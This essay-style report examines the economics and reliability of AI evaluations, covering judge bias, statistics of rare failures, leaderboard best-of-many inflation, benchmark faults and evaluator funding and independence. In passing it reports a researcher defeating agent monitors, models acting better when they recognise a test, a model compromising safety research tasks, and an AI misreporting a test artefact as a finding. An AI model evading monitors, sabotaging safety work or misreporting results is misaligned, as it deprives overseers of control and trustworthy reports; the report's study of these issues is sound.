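More capable models were no less prone to self-preference, and were sometimes more so, in a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, reported in Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026). The size of the effect seems to depend on the task. In Garg's *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (2026), models scoring stories favoured their own family's only slightly.

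Prediction-powered inference can correct for self-preference, but only if the tester measures it separately for each model. A developer comparing its new model with nine rivals can't use one correction for all ten, because the judge may overrate the new model while scoring the others accurately. At 1,070 labels per model, the full comparison would need 10,700 labels and cost $214,000 in human labour alone.

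Models also make mistakes when interpreting tests. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round of Epoch's work in which GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models. It gave them too few tokens, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer, and it then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A thousand more runs with the same setting would have made the false finding look stronger.

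### What large numbers of checks can show

Cheap checks are most useful for showing that a failure is rare. If a model fails on a fraction p of its trials, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, where n now counts trials rather than human labels. That chance falls below 5 per cent once p exceeds about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A tester who sees no failures can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. One failure raises that limit to about 4.7/n.

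At 95 per cent confidence, 300 trials without a failure put the failure rate below 1 per cent, and 300,000 put it below one in 100,000. Having people check 300,000 trials at $20 each would cost $6 million, while machine checks at $0.05 each would cost $15,000. Running the agent 300,000 times might cost far more than the machine checks, about $550,000 at HAL's average of $1.84 per rollout.

A judge doesn't have to be very accurate for this purpose. If it catches only half of all failures, the limit doubles to 6/n, but running a thousand times as many trials lowers it far more. False alarms don't invalidate the result as long as people check them, although at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent this human checking would cost four times as much as the machine checks.

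The tester needs to know roughly what fraction of failures the judge catches, and can estimate this by planting known failures among the trials and counting how many the judge flags. This works only if the planted failures resemble real ones. A judge that catches every crude attempt to steal data may miss every subtle one, in which case even a large number of clean trials would provide no evidence about how often subtle attempts occur.

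The trials also have to be independent. A developer might run 30 scenarios 100 times each and report 3,000 trials without a failure. If those trials were independent, the result would put the failure rate below 0.1 per cent. But if the model either always fails in a given scenario or never does, the repeats add nothing, and the 30 scenarios only show that the failure rate is below about 10 per cent. Writing more scenarios would lower that limit, but it takes design work as well as computing.

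Finally, the trials have to represent the conditions the tester cares about. A rate measured on ordinary requests doesn't apply to an attacker who keeps trying until something works, or to a model that behaves better when it recognises a test. Monitoring a model in use comes closer, because the trials are real requests and there are millions of them. Even then, the result holds only while people keep using the model in much the same way.

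## Why might a developer buy many checks instead of good ones?

Outsiders can count the tests in a system card, but they can rarely tell how good the tests are. A developer that wants to impress customers, investors or regulators may therefore get more credit for adding ten tests than for improving one. It can also gain from quantity by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best score.

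### Rewarding what outsiders can count

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom set out the standard model of this problem in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). In it, an employee has two tasks, and the employer can measure only one. In one of their examples, a school pays teachers according to pupils' test scores, so teachers may spend more time on what the tests cover and less on encouraging curiosity or creative thinking.

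A simple version for evaluation has a developer choosing n, the number of its tests, and q, their quality. Outsiders see only the number and reward it at a rate of a per unit. The developer also gains 1 per unit of quality whatever outsiders think, because good tests help it build better models. Its costs are:

cost = n²/2 + q²/2 + nq/2

The last term makes number and quality compete, as they do when both need the same engineers, chips and days before a release. The developer maximises a × n + q − cost. For values of a between 0.5 and 2, its best choice is:

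n = (4a − 2)/3 and q = (4 − 2a)/3

A higher reward leads the developer to buy more checks of lower quality. The table measures the information outsiders get as the number of checks times their quality (n × q), since they would learn nothing from a thousand worthless checks.

| Reward for number (a) | Number (n) | Quality (q) | Information (n × q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
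| 1.25 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Some reward for the number of tests helps, because at the lowest rate the developer runs no tests at all. Above a rate of 1.25, a higher reward leads to more tests but less information. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that employers who can't measure an important part of a job should reduce the reward for the part they can measure, sometimes to nothing.

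Whether rewarding a developer for the number of checks also raises their quality depends on the sign of the last term in the cost. If adding checks makes it easier to improve them, the term is negative and the reward raises quality too. For example, a developer might build a system for running checks at scale and then use it to find the ones that give erratic results.

### What a system card shows

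Customers and investors can use a system card to compare a model with its rivals on a long list of benchmarks, and a regulator can check that the card contains the summaries the law requires. OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to sell shares at valuations in the trillions of dollars, and *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports that they face pressure to keep releasing slightly better models to justify those prices.

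The quality of a developer's checks is harder for outsiders to see than the number. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, some of which depended on internal software, private grading methods or very large computing budgets. The card did include a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Simula's researchers thought that Anthropic had presented this too quietly, under a reassuring headline, and they saw similar problems across the industry.

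Readers may not even know whether a card describes the model they are using. *Silent Updates* (2026) found that six of nine providers publish safety comparisons between versions, but that no public mechanism links those results to the model in service. DeepSeek, for example, used the name "deepseek-chat" for a succession of systems over 19 months.

Even specialist graders give credit for breadth. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists "10+ evaluations reported" among the merits of Anthropic's biological testing. The institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) ranks OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because of its "broader evaluation suite". The index also covers whether independent experts had reviewed the quality of each company's dangerous-capability tests, but it found no mention of such a review at any of the nine companies, so the graders could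 not compare them on that question.

Better documentation might not stop developers from choosing many checks over good ones. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes a standard format for reporting tests, warns that developers could present a high score for complete documentation as proof of rigorous testing.

### Publishing the best of many

Chatbot Arena is a website where users submit a prompt, compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score for each model. A model that leads another by 50 points should win about 57 per cent of their contests.

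*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) studied 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a developer with its own models on the leaderboard. The study found that a few companies had privately tested many unreleased versions without having to publish every score. Meta tested 27 in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025. The researchers found no private tests by academic laboratories.

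Private testing can raise a published score even if all the versions are equally good. Each score contains some luck, and a company that picks the highest score also picks good luck. If the luck has a standard deviation of σ, the best of N scores will on average be too high by:

| Versions tested (N) | Average excess |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56σ |
| 10 | 1.54σ |
| 27 | 2.0σ |
| 50 | 2.25σ |

Singh and colleagues tested this by entering the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

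Arena, the leaderboard's operator, replied that the two copies' margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary statistical noise. That is true, but a company exploits such noise when it publishes the best of several scores. How much it can gain by doing so matters more than whether the difference was noise.

Singh and colleagues' simulation suggests a large gain, but their paper puts it at about 50 points from 20 versions in one place and about 100 points from 10 in another. In Arena's own simulation, the gain was about 11 points from 50 versions with 3,000 votes each. A rough calculation of the gain from luck alone supports Arena's figure. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, the standard error of a score (σ) is about 6 points, so the best of 50 identical versions should score about 14 points too high. For luck alone to produce a gain of 50 points from 20 versions,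 σ would have to be about 27 points.

Most of a gain that large would have to come from real differences between the versions. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note on the simulation, the operators say this is not a problem because a benchmark should help developers find their best model. That is reasonable if the version that wins the most votes is also better in other ways, but it may only be better at winning votes. In a statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), the operators said Meta should have made it clearer that the version of Llama 4 it entered was customised for human preference. They added the publicly available version to the leaderboard and tightened their rules.

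Running more versions also gives a developer more users' prompts to train on. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70 per cent, its win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, with limited benefit on other tasks. Arena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 items and uses a model as the judge, so the result is weak evidence of how people would vote.

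The operators also deny favouring anyone. They say that they published their policy on private tests in March 2024, that any provider may use it, and that a developer can't just report its highest score because the site publishes only the score of the model the developer releases. New votes after the release gradually remove the effect of luck from that score. The operators promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 versions at once, they would mark its score as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes. Willison was disappointed by an earlier reply because it didn't address the scores that developers never publish. Singh and colleagues wanted the site to publish every score and suggested a limit of three private versions at a time.

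The same mechanism could affect a safety test. Suppose a noisy test wrongly passes an unsafe model 20 per cent of the time, and a developer tests ten equally unsafe versions. If the errors are independent, there is an 89 per cent chance that at least one version passes. The pass would look suspicious only to a reader who saw all ten results. There is no documented case of a developer doing this with a safety test. Retesting the chosen version on unused tasks would remove most of the bias, but many benchmarks have no suitable tasks held back. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* cites a review in which 12 of 17 agent benchmarks lacked an adequate set of such tasks.

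### Longer cards and missing trials

If outsiders reward number, published testing should grow faster than its quality. The first half of that prediction is easy to check for Anthropic.

| Model | Date | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 6 pages of assessment |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | just over 40 pages |
| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 120 pages |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 232 pages |

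The first figure comes from Workroom Productions' *How do LLM Makers Assess their Models?* (2026) and the last from the blog kingjinsight. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 was nearly three times as long as the one before it, which gives the second figure. Other companies wrote much less. In mid-2025 the Future of Life Institute counted about 32 pages for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, 17 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and none for xAI's Grok 3.

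Page counts are weak evidence about quality, because a longer system card may contain more tests or better explanations of the same ones. About 29 pages of the card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 covered an assessment of deception, hidden goals and similar behaviour that earlier cards lacked. Some pages also describe the weaknesses of tests. For example, Anthropic called its influence-campaign test for Mythos 5.1 inconclusive, which a company that cared only about looking thorough would probably have left out.

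The record on human trials fits the prediction better. In an uplift trial, researchers compare how well people do a dangerous task with and without help from a model. This is one of the most direct ways to measure misuse risk, but it is slow and expensive. According to the Future of Life Institute, none of the nine companies had reported running an uplift trial on its current flagship model by June 2026. Anthropic ran trials for Claude Opus 4.6 but not for Opus 4.7, whose card is 232 pages long. OpenAI had not mentioned a randomised trial since its GPT-5 card. Google had the results of an outside laboratory trial, but that trial covered the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

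The gap at Anthropic may be justified. The company already applied its stronger protections against biological misuse to Opus 4.7, which was less capable than its unreleased Mythos Preview, so another trial might not have changed any decision.

### Faults in popular benchmarks

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) checked the quality of ten popular agent benchmarks. Seven had tasks that an agent could pass without the intended ability, seven had grading that did not always recognise success correctly, and all ten had weaknesses in how they reported results.

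On one airline benchmark, an agent that does nothing passes 38 per cent of the tasks, more than the 35 per cent scored by an agent based on GPT-4o. Some of the tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. On these, the agent should look up the rules and refuse, but an empty response also passes.

Later testers paid for results that are hard to interpret, for the same reason. Kapoor and colleagues spent $53 testing GPT-5 on 50 of the airline tasks, and it scored 30 per cent, below the 38 per cent that an agent scores by doing nothing. At least six of their other 13 runs also scored below 38 per cent. GPT-5 is more useful than an idle agent, but an agent that tries to help can make a wrong change and fail a task that an idle one would pass. The score therefore reflects both competence and caution.

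Other faults were larger. An agent could score 100 per cent on SWE-Lancer, a set of paid software jobs, without completing any of them. KernelBench, which tests code for specialised chips, overstated agents' success by 31 percentage points. On SWE-bench Verified, weak checks put 24 per cent of the top 50 leaderboard positions in the wrong order. Zhu and colleagues also used their checklist to repair a hacking benchmark still in development, which cut its overestimate by 33 points.

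Answer keys can be wrong too. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam and found 16 with incorrect or physically impossible reference answers. A model that answered all 99 correctly would be marked wrong on those 16.

Developers did use some of these tests for safety decisions. OpenAI's 2025 system card for o3 listed five evaluations of whether the model could help improve AI systems, including SWE-Lancer and SWE-bench Verified. Faults that let agents pass too easily exaggerate a model's ability. That makes a product look better than it is, but in a test for dangerous abilities it overstates the risk, which is the safer error. Faults that make tasks impossible understate the model's ability and could hide a dangerous one.

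These audits don't show that rewarding quantity caused the faults. Universities built many of the benchmarks, and academics also have reasons to publish quickly. Developers may have used what was available.

### Less time to test

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) says the story relied on eight people familiar with the matter, who described less thorough testing with fewer resources. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that testers had been given six months for GPT-4 and now sometimes got less than a week. When the AI newsletter Obsolete asked OpenAI about the story, a spokesperson explained the company's general approach by pointing to its updated safety framework, but did not dispute the shorter time.

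Outside testers described similar time pressure to Axios in July 2026, saying they sometimes got only days of access. OpenAI and Google each told the Future of Life Institute that the longest continuous access they gave an outside evaluator before release was between two and three weeks. OpenAI said it also gave testers higher usage limits than ordinary customers, though it still capped their use. Both accounts could be right, since most testers may get less time than the maximum.

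A shorter deadline pushes developers towards automated tests even if nobody rewards them for running more tests. A developer with enough chips can run a thousand automated tests at once and finish in a few days, but it can't finish a two-month laboratory trial in a week by hiring more people. Automation could also explain part of the cut in testing time, since a developer may now finish in days what used to take weeks. Some evaluators want to avoid the release deadline by testing earlier. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the outside evaluator Apollo Research, argues for testing during training because a misaligned model could do harm inside the company before its release.

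### When more checks are better checks

The number and quality of checks often aren't separate, although the argument so far implies they are. For example, repeated attempts can show how dependable a model is.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models got 96 to 98 per cent right on single tries, but averaged 85.8 per cent when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and the variants in a family. Across all 18 models, the gap between what a model could get right given several tries and what it got right every time ranged from 8 to 80 percentage points.

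Some of that drop is arithmetic. A model that is right 97 per cent of the time will get four independent answers in a row right only 89 per cent of the time. The questions were also unusually hard for models, because the researchers built each family from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong, so the results don't show how often the best models fail on ordinary easy questions. Still, a buyer who saw only the single-try scores would overestimate how dependable the models were. The researchers work at Google, so a developer paid for a test that exposed weaknesses in its own products.

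Automated rewording can add similar information. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) used a model to write different versions of benchmark questions, and model judges to check that the meaning had not changed. People agreed with those checks on about 97 to 98 per cent of the pairs they reviewed. With several versions of each question, a tester can separate reliable knowledge from answers that depend on the wording, which matters to someone choosing between models with the same score. If two models both score 60 per cent, one might always get the same 60 per cent of questions right, while the other gets every question right in 60 per cent of its wordings.

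More attempts per task can change a study's conclusions. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) tracked the gap between how often models write working code and how often that code is also secure. Google's newest models narrowed the gap significantly only when the researchers took 50 samples per task. With 50 samples, the gap widened in the middle generation of models from Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot, but the researchers didn't see this with one sample. A study that compared only the first and newest versions would also have missed the widening.

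Repeating a faulty test doesn't fix it, however. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which includes the airline tasks, introduced the rule that an agent must pass a task on every attempt. An agent that does nothing would pass the same 38 per cent of those tasks on all eight attempts and look perfectly consistent. Adding more model judges has a similar weakness when they share the same errors.

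The other main argument against the multitask prediction is that bad tests cost developers money. In an invented example, a developer must choose between two training methods, one of which would produce a model worth $50 million more. If a poor test picks the better method 60 per cent of the time and a good one 90 per cent, the good test is worth an extra $15 million. Companies sometimes pay for better tests for similar reasons. Cisco told Axios that it had built its own benchmark for its new security models because it had no better way to measure what they could do.

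A developer's incentive to buy good tests is strongest when the developer would itself be harmed by a mistake. It loses sales if a test misses a flaw that annoys customers, but most of the harm falls on other people if a test misses an ability that helps a criminal attack a hospital. The multitask model therefore predicts that developers will have better tests for product decisions than for rare, serious risks. Nobody has published a check of this prediction, which would require auditors to grade a developer's private product tests and its published safety tests by the same standard.

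The claim that outside rewards make developers choose worse tests is still a prediction. Researchers have shown that choosing the best of several scores inflates the result and that widely used benchmarks had serious faults, but they haven't shown that any developer gave up a better test to run more tests.

### What the rules reward

Laws and codes can change these incentives by directly requiring good checks. The main rules differ widely, according to the Future of Life Institute's summaries.

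| Rule | Tests must exist or appear in a report | Tests must be good |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315: reports on new models | Summaries of risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators | Only as far as the developer's own framework requires |
| Illinois SB 315: yearly audit from 2028 | An outside auditor checks that the developer followed its framework | Only as far as the framework requires |
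| EU Code of Practice, for companies that sign it | Evaluations of each serious risk | Valid, reproducible and at least state of the art, with strong efforts to bring out a model's full abilities |
| Shanghai draft standard, not binding | A detailed evaluation report | Analysis of false positives and false negatives |

The EU code comes closest to rewarding quality. It calls for companies to give qualified outside evaluators enough access, time and computing, and it lists human uplift trials as an example of a suitable method. Because trials are only an example, a company could sign the code without ever running one.

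The American disclosure rules mostly make testing visible. A developer that must publish its results can't quietly skip the tests, but it also has more reason to run a large number of them. The Illinois audit rule goes further by giving an auditor the unredacted documents and forbidding the developer to tie the auditor's pay to the findings. Even so, the auditor checks the developer against promises that the developer wrote. If a developer promises in its framework to run 20 benchmarks, it could pass the audit by running all 20, including any that an agent can pass by doing nothing.

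## Who pays outside evaluators, and does it affect their findings?

Outside evaluators rely on fees from developers, free use of developers' models, philanthropy and government budgets, usually in some combination. Nobody has measured whether the source of the money changes what they find in AI models. The best evidence of a possible effect comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own auditors, and the auditors reported far less pollution than the factories emitted.

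### Fees, free tokens, grants and taxes

METR depends on donations. Its tax filing for 2024, summarised in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, shows revenue of $13.6 million, 99.7 per cent of it from contributions. METR spent $8.2 million that year and ended it with $5.4 million, enough for about eight months at the same rate of spending. One large gift came through the Audacious Project, a group of philanthropists that raised about $38 million for METR and the research institute RAND to develop tests for dangerous capabilities. METR's share was about $17 million, according to its *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024).

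METR takes no money from AI companies, and it refuses donations that employees of frontier developers make or direct. Its founder, Beth Barnes, once described a looser rule that allowed gifts from such employees if they weren't senior decision-makers and the gifts made up less than half of METR's funding.

METR does accept free tokens from developers, and uses a lot of them. At a hypothetical price of $1 per million tokens, running AISI's hacking suite a hundred times at its higher token limit could cost nearly $1.8 million, more than a fifth of METR's spending in 2024. A developer that withdrew its free tokens could hurt METR about as much as a donor that withdrew a large grant. Donors can cover this cost instead. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $600,000 for computing from the foundation Coefficient Giving in July 2026 and $22.7 million for general support in October.

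Apollo Research tests whether models will deceive their developers. According to *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it generally asks for a fair market price because it wants evaluation to work like other established industries. It refuses fees that depend on the result, and takes no other grants or investments from the organisations it tests. Staff with a financial interest in a developer do not take part in evaluating its models.

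Apollo has also received philanthropic funding. *Apollo Research General Support* records a $2,178,700 grant from Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving. Apollo Research (2026) announced in January that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and was setting up a team to build products for monitoring AI agents. The developers it tests could become customers for those products, which would give it another reason to keep them happy. Its published conflict-of-interest rules don't mention such sales.

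OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in cash or in credits for using its models, though some decline. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI promises that payment never depends on the result. But the contract excerpts in the same document treat the assessor's own work and the terms of the agreement, presumably including the fee, as confidential. They also require the assessor to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing research based on an unreleased model.

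OpenAI paid Epoch AI to produce the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. The contract barred Epoch AI from disclosing the payment until about the time OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, and some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know who was paying. Epoch AI later said it should have bargained harder for the right to tell them.

Two of the main public evaluators are AISI in the UK and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In 2025, AISI reported a budget of £66 million a year. Congress set aside up to $10 million for CAISI in 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute, less than METR raised that year. Developers can't cut off a publicly funded evaluator's income, but a government may have its own reasons to stay on good terms with them. The UK government signed agreements with Anthropic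 and OpenAI in 2025 about using AI in public services.

### Staying on the developer's good side

Evaluators funded by donors or taxpayers still depend on developers for access to unreleased models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says in its guidance that developers may bring in outside assessors at the times and depths "most likely to produce meaningful test signals", which leaves the choice with the developer. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because access is voluntary, "you have to stay on their good side". He thought this led to short testing periods and usage limits.

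Usage limits can rule out a test that the evaluator could easily afford. If four testers equally share a connection that handles 2 million tokens a minute, each can use 500,000 tokens a minute. One pass through AISI's hacking suite at the higher limit could use 17.75 billion tokens, which would take one tester almost 25 days. That is longer than the two to three weeks that OpenAI and Google reported as their longest access before release.

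The usual safeguard against bias is a ban on fees that depend on findings, but evaluators still have an incentive to please a client who might hire them again. In a hypothetical example, an evaluator expects $5 million of future work from a developer if it keeps the contract. Its chance of keeping the contract is 90 per cent after a favourable report and 60 per cent after an unfavourable one. The unfavourable report therefore costs it $1.5 million in revenue on average, even though no fee depends on the findings. A nonprofit that charges nothing has a similar problem if donors fund it because of its access to developers.

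### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Apollo argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face break-in, because they arose much earlier in development. It wanted evaluators to work inside the companies with the same access as employees. Amodei committed Anthropic to this that month, comparing the evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI.

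Anthropic started with METR on 15 October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company gave the team equipment and workspace. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. METR easily meets the financial condition, but the operational one is harder to meet because its staff use Anthropic's equipment and METR relies on free tokens.

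OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with four evaluators, Apollo, METR, Goodfire and the nonprofit research laboratory Transluce. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge, because each team gets only the access that OpenAI and the evaluator agree it needs. A team of six from Apollo will spend four months studying whether models could covertly work against their developers. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Goodfire, a company that studies models' internal workings, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, which Mowshowitz thinks looks much like contract work.

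Who will pay these teams is less clear than what they will do. Under METR's rules, its donors pay for its staff at both companies, while the developers supply the models and computing. Accenture and Goodfire are businesses and presumably charge for their work. Apollo's policy suggests that OpenAI is paying it a market rate. If so, OpenAI is paying Apollo but not METR. The two are studying different questions, however, so their work doesn't offer a useful comparison of paid and unpaid evaluators.

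Apollo's publication terms with OpenAI are better than those in OpenAI's 2025 contract excerpts. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

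### What METR has published

An evaluator can depend on a developer's goodwill and still publish findings the developer might not like. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes placing a researcher inside Anthropic for several weeks to attack the software that monitors the company's AI agents. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR thought current models would find this very hard, because the monitors would almost certainly have caught the researcher if they had also read the researcher's notes.

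In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic could not block METR's conclusions.

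A few weeks earlier, METR had worked under stricter terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and suggested only minor changes. In the later review, Anthropic had no veto but removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative about AI-driven research. It said it did so to protect information that "could accelerate other AI developers". There was more to remove because the later review drew on far more confidential material than the earlier one, which relied only on Anthropic's risk report.

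These reviews can't show whether payment or access influences evaluators in general. Readers can see the criticism METR published, but not criticism that an evaluator softened or problems it decided not to investigate. To measure bias, someone would have to compare evaluators' reports with a more reliable measurement of the same thing.

### The experiment in Gujarat

Gujarat requires each factory with a high potential to pollute to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor measures the factory's air and water pollution and reports to the state regulator. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 factories over two years.

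About half the factories, selected at random, kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the others, the researchers changed several things at once. They assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to cover a proper audit. Independent engineers then repeated the measurements at some of the factories. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'.

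Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulate air pollution, such as dust and soot, but the true figure was 59 per cent. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

The new system made auditors 80 per cent less likely to report a reading as legal when it wasn't. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the main problem was the incentives. The factories also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, which in a normal distribution would move a factory from the median to about the 42nd percentile.

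### What carries over to AI

The experiment is strong evidence that inspectors who depend on the companies they inspect can produce badly biased reports. It doesn't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid, because the new system also assigned inspectors at random, raised their fees and added repeat measurements. Paying AI evaluators from a central pool without those other changes might do much less.

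| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, new system | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator | Factory | Random draw | Usually the developer |
| Who pays | Factory | Central pool | Developer, donors or government |
| Is the inspection compulsory? | Yes | Yes | Mostly not |
| Does anyone repeat the measurements? | Rarely | Yes, on a random sample | Rarely |

Gujarat's auditors measured physical quantities against a legal limit, so an engineer could repeat a reading and show that it was wrong. Two competent evaluators might disagree about whether a model would try to deceive its developer, even if neither is biased. Some AI tests would be much easier to check. For example, a second team could repeat a hacking test with the same tools and token limit if the developer kept a copy of the model.

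The factories also couldn't avoid an audit by refusing to let auditors in. An AI developer can usually keep evaluators out, and paying them from a pool would leave it with most of that power. AI evaluators' biases also may not all favour developers. An organisation whose donors worry about catastrophe might be tempted to exaggerate a danger, and the Gujarat results offer little evidence about that kind of bias.

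### Reforming payment

The closest equivalent to Gujarat's reform would be a compulsory fee on frontier developers, paid into a pool that an independent body used to hire evaluators. If the pool were voluntary, a developer that disliked an evaluation could leave. Raising the money would be relatively easy, since METR's entire spending in 2024 equaled about seven hours of Anthropic's estimated spending on development compute in the first half of 2026. A flat fee would burden small developers much more than large ones, so the fee would probably need to depend on the developer's size.

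Random assignment is limited by a shortage of experts. If only three organisations can test for a particular biological risk, a developer will soon have worked with all three, and each will know that it may be assigned to that developer again the next year. Even so, the developer could no longer drop an evaluator for criticising it. Confidentiality is a more serious objection. METR already has access to secrets at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and frequent random draws would spread such secrets to more organisations. A safer version might draw from a short list of vetted evaluators for each kind of risk and appoint the one chosen for a term of several years that the developer couldn't end early.

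Governments could pay for evaluations themselves, as the UK does, but they would have to compete with developers for staff, and a public evaluator's budget would depend on politics. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that the White House preferred the industry to find ways to police itself.

Some researchers want payment rules written into a common standard. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks that evaluators have no other significant business with the developer and take no payment that depends on their findings. It also calls for funding that stays reliable after an unflattering report, which addresses the problem of repeat business. The letter doesn't specify a fund or who should contribute to it.

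A formal accreditation system could be used to determine which evaluators meet such a standard. But Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether advanced AI systems might try to undermine human control. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. UK AISI also thinks the science is too young for an outside evaluation to certify a model as safe. Accreditation could still cover simpler things, such as whether the evaluator disclosed its income and kept adequate records.

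Independence rules can also miss important relationships. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticises AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, because its employment check misses evaluators' recent jobs at a developer and pending job offers. The standard also lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and can't stop a developer from using future access as leverage.

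### Ties that payment rules don't reach

Nonprofit evaluators may get their money from people who invest in AI. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), Bak-Coleman describes how billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund the charities that support evaluators, while staff move between all three. He asks how people would react if investors in oil companies funded the groups that inspected those companies. The comparison is a fair test of public trust, but it doesn't show that any donor has changed a finding.

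Evaluators and AI companies also have close personal ties. Curi reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR said he joined after the investigation ended. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to people at AI companies, and that it works from a building that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic if it were held to the standards that accountants must meet.

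AI companies and safety officials reply that the field has always been small, and that former employees of frontier developers are well suited to testing frontier models. They have a point about the shortage. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by thirteen writers, discusses how California should verify developers' claims. One of the writers has since joined Anthropic, two have joined Coefficient Giving, and a member of the report's advisory group has joined OpenAI. A ban on anyone with a past, present or likely future link to developers or their donors might leave very few qualified people. A narrower rule could bar evaluators from accepting a job with a developer for a year after assessing it.

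### What the rules require

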